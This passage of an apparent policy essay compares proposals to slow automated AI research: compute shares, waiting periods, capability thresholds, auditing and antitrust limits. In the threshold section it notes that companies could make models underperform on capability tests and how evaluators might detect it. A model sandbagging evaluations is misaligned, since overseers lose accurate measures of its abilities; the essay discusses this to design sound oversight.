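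The results suggest that Large's extra chips help it less than the 100:1 ratio implies. Small could have developed half of these innovations even with no limit on Large. Large's advantage lies in the half that took more compute to develop, in testing at full size, and in the number of ideas it can try at once. If both had the same compute for experiments, Large would lose most of that advantage, but it would still have more researchers and whatever methods it had already kept secret.

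Slowing progress for everyone is harder. Every FLOP figure in the table is below 10^22, the level at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval for training runs. Eight H100s is also half the smallest cluster that the draft would monitor. This is a good reason for the draft to restrict research into better methods directly, in addition to limiting compute. But a direct restriction has to define which ideas are prohibited, and an inspector would struggle to prove that someone was working on one with a whiteboard and a few chips.

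### How much a cap would slow research

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods come from experiment compute, which is very different from Barnett's conclusion. The paper forecasts time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Under its assumption, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so a horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight. The paper calls the assumption contestable and notes that it rules out runaway progress from better software alone.

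If the assumption is right, a share and a fixed budget would have very different long-run effects. Under the 5% rule, Large's research compute would immediately fall to a tenth of its previous level and then grow as fast as its chip holdings, so progress would eventually return to its old rate. Under a fixed budget combined with a per-run cap, neither experiments nor final runs could grow, and progress would slow towards a standstill. A standstill seems unlikely given how little compute researchers needed to find many of the methods on Barnett's list, but the comparison is still a good reason to think a fixed budget would slow research for longer than a share would.

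The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model, in which AI takes over more and more of the research. To estimate the effect of its 70% and 25% minimums, the group assumes that the minimums begin once AI has fully automated software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The group also assumes that published safety research improves a company's models as much as another 5% of its compute would. Added to the 5% that the minimums leave over, this gives a company the equivalent of 10% of its compute for making its models more capable.

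That is a fifth of what Large uses for research in the example. How much a fivefold cut would slow Large depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Large's growth rate would fall by 15% with the exponent of 0.1 from the earlier example, but to about a third of its former level with an exponent of two-thirds. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to rule out either value.

The AI Futures Project concludes that its rule would provide much more time, but mostly while AI systems were still relatively weak. It would rather have the extra time later, when the systems would be more dangerous and could help more with safety research. The group therefore suggests measuring capabilities regularly and adjusting the shares.

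### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits which models may do AI research instead of how much compute the research may use. For a set time after finishing a new model, a company could sell it to customers but not use it to develop the next one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but includes a speed limit on self-improving AI among his five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will start with 14 days and may lengthen the period over time.

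Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. These are his median delays to two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

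The effect on the later milestone is larger because a waiting period matters more when progress is fast. A three-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one if models improve slowly, but far behind it if AI has already sped up research several times over.

These estimates have wide margins of error. They also depend on the generous assumption that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its research model in many steps, none significant by itself.

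Lifland calls 60 to 90 days a good first step but wants a longer wait. The AI Futures Project's best guess in August was nine months. Westover suggests six months, or a ban on AI research that uses any model made after January 2026.

A long waiting period would do little harm if fears of runaway progress turn out to be wrong. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much should not mind if researchers have to use an older model. The public would also get new models before the company's own researchers, who now often get them first.

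A nine-month rule would remove one of Large's advantages. If Large normally keeps its best model to itself for four months while its researchers use it, that secrecy would no longer help its research. Both firms might then work with the same nine-month-old model, assuming Large had sold access to it. But Large could still run a hundred times as many agents as Small, and let each one reason for longer to make up for the model's age.

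Auditors would need to review a model's activity and decide whether it amounted to AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could do this after some practice, and that the rule would ideally exempt safety work. If the rule covered only AI developers, an outside customer such as a contractor could use Large's newest model to design better training methods and sell them to Large.

### Limits that begin at a threshold

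The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is more wary of slowing AI down because it expects AI to bring large benefits through economic growth and new medicines. It proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Nothing would change for companies below the thresholds.

Once a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from the risky research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or preparing society for more capable AI. IFP gives no percentages and proposes incentives, whereas the AI Futures Project would impose minimums. IFP also says that AI might still improve much faster under such pacing than it does today.

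For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures. They include building a data centre whose computations outsiders could fully verify and giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The measures should be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless, and they should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

If the thresholds were based on the scale of automated research, Large would probably reach them first. Large would then move its compute elsewhere, and Small could catch up until it reached the thresholds too. This would narrow the gap without limiting anyone's chips, but only if the incentives were strong enough to make Large give up its lead.

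A bigger difficulty is deciding what to measure. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude "led" is one possible indicator, but it comes from the company's own models. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Lawmakers might instead use tests on research problems. In one test, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open safety problem, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. That result comes from a single project, which is a weak basis for a legal threshold.

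A threshold could also be based on the overall speed of progress, but different indexes can give different results. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster progress after the release of its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A company could have been over a threshold on one index and under it on the other.

Companies would also have a reason to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could often detect this by fine-tuning a model on research tasks and seeing how much it improves. Evaluators could also use AI to search a company's work for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. The group would include some private tests in the index so companies could not prepare for them.

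### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest way around the 70% minimum is to disguise research as service to customers. Large could sell inference to an outside company that used it to generate training data, and then buy the data. It could also train on its ordinary customers' conversations.

The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on data from serving customers. This would take away the extra training data that Large gets from having more customers. It would also hurt Small if Small were subject to the rule, because Small could not buy another developer's outputs for distillation.

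Some loopholes would remain. A company could generate a large stock of training data before the rule took effect and use it later. It could also keep making inference more efficient, which would help its research agents as well as its customers.

Auditors would have to measure shares by compute rather than by number of chips. Otherwise Large could give its researchers the newest hardware and leave the rest to its customers. If the research chips were twice as fast as the others, 5% of the chips would provide about 9.5% of the compute.

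Safety research is much harder to separate from capability research. A method that helps a model follow instructions, for example, may also make it more useful and more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mix of both, and companies to know far more about their research than any regulator. It therefore relies on publication to discourage misuse of the safety allocation. A company that used its allocation for ordinary research would pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors.

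But if companies had to publish everything, they would avoid using their production code in safety experiments, and the experiments would be less relevant to their actual models. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, if auditors who could see all of the code agreed. The project would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

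That caution is sensible, because the modelled slowdown depends on the safety allocation doing little for capabilities. If the allocation were as useful to Large as private research, Large would in effect have 30% of its compute for improving its models instead of 10%. That isn't much of a cut from the 50% it used before.

The AI Futures Project wants auditors inside the companies to check the allocations, with about the same access as privileged employees. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties are harsh enough. An agreement between rival governments would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic on a data centre's network.

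Auditors may not get the access they need. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that AI companies have admitted outside evaluators but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Compute limits have an advantage here, because an auditor who only has to establish which jobs ran on which chips needs to know fewer secrets than one who has to judge whether a model is safe. That advantage disappears when the auditor has to decide whether an experiment was really about safety.

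### Critics and alternatives

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls limits on research compute "input limits" and says they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, has suggested that Meta might shift more of its compute from research to inference. But Leicht considers input limits fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and with limits on how much progress it may make at a time.

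His criticism seems fair for shares that depend on the purpose of each computation. It is weaker against a tight budget on total research compute, though the regulator would still have to distinguish research from service.

The main alternative to capping research compute is to stop a company only when its models become too dangerous. Lifland contrasts the caps with Amodei's approach, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so approval would depend on disputed judgments and companies would press for favourable ones. He also points out that a company's methods can be stolen before it deploys anything dangerous.

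The AI Futures Project still thinks that limits on risk would work best if governments could assess risk well. Such limits would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, and a compute cap does not. But a cap treats all companies alike and leaves less room for favouritism. If an official ignores a violation, the records of compute use can show it, whereas an assessor who underestimates a risk can always claim to have made an honest judgment.

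Jakub Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity would spare regulators from classifying experiments. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he has not specified what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

Any of these measures could reduce American companies' lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that restrictions on American research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy.

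ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check. It cites an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months. If every halving of compute causes the same delay, each one sets a lab back a little over three months. The fivefold cut in Large's effective research compute under the AI Futures Project's rule would then set Large back about seven and a half months.

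That is slightly more than the present lead, but only a little over half the lead American companies would have if nobody copied them. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese companies gain from copying. The AI Futures Project is somewhat more optimistic. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely, and adds that the American companies could speed up again if China came close.

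Companies could also agree on a limit without a law. But a promise between competitors to do less research could violate American antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts might treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Companies might need the government to take part, or Congress to pass a new exemption. Anthropic avoided this problem by adopting its 14-day waiting period alone, but that means the period doesn't bind its competitors.
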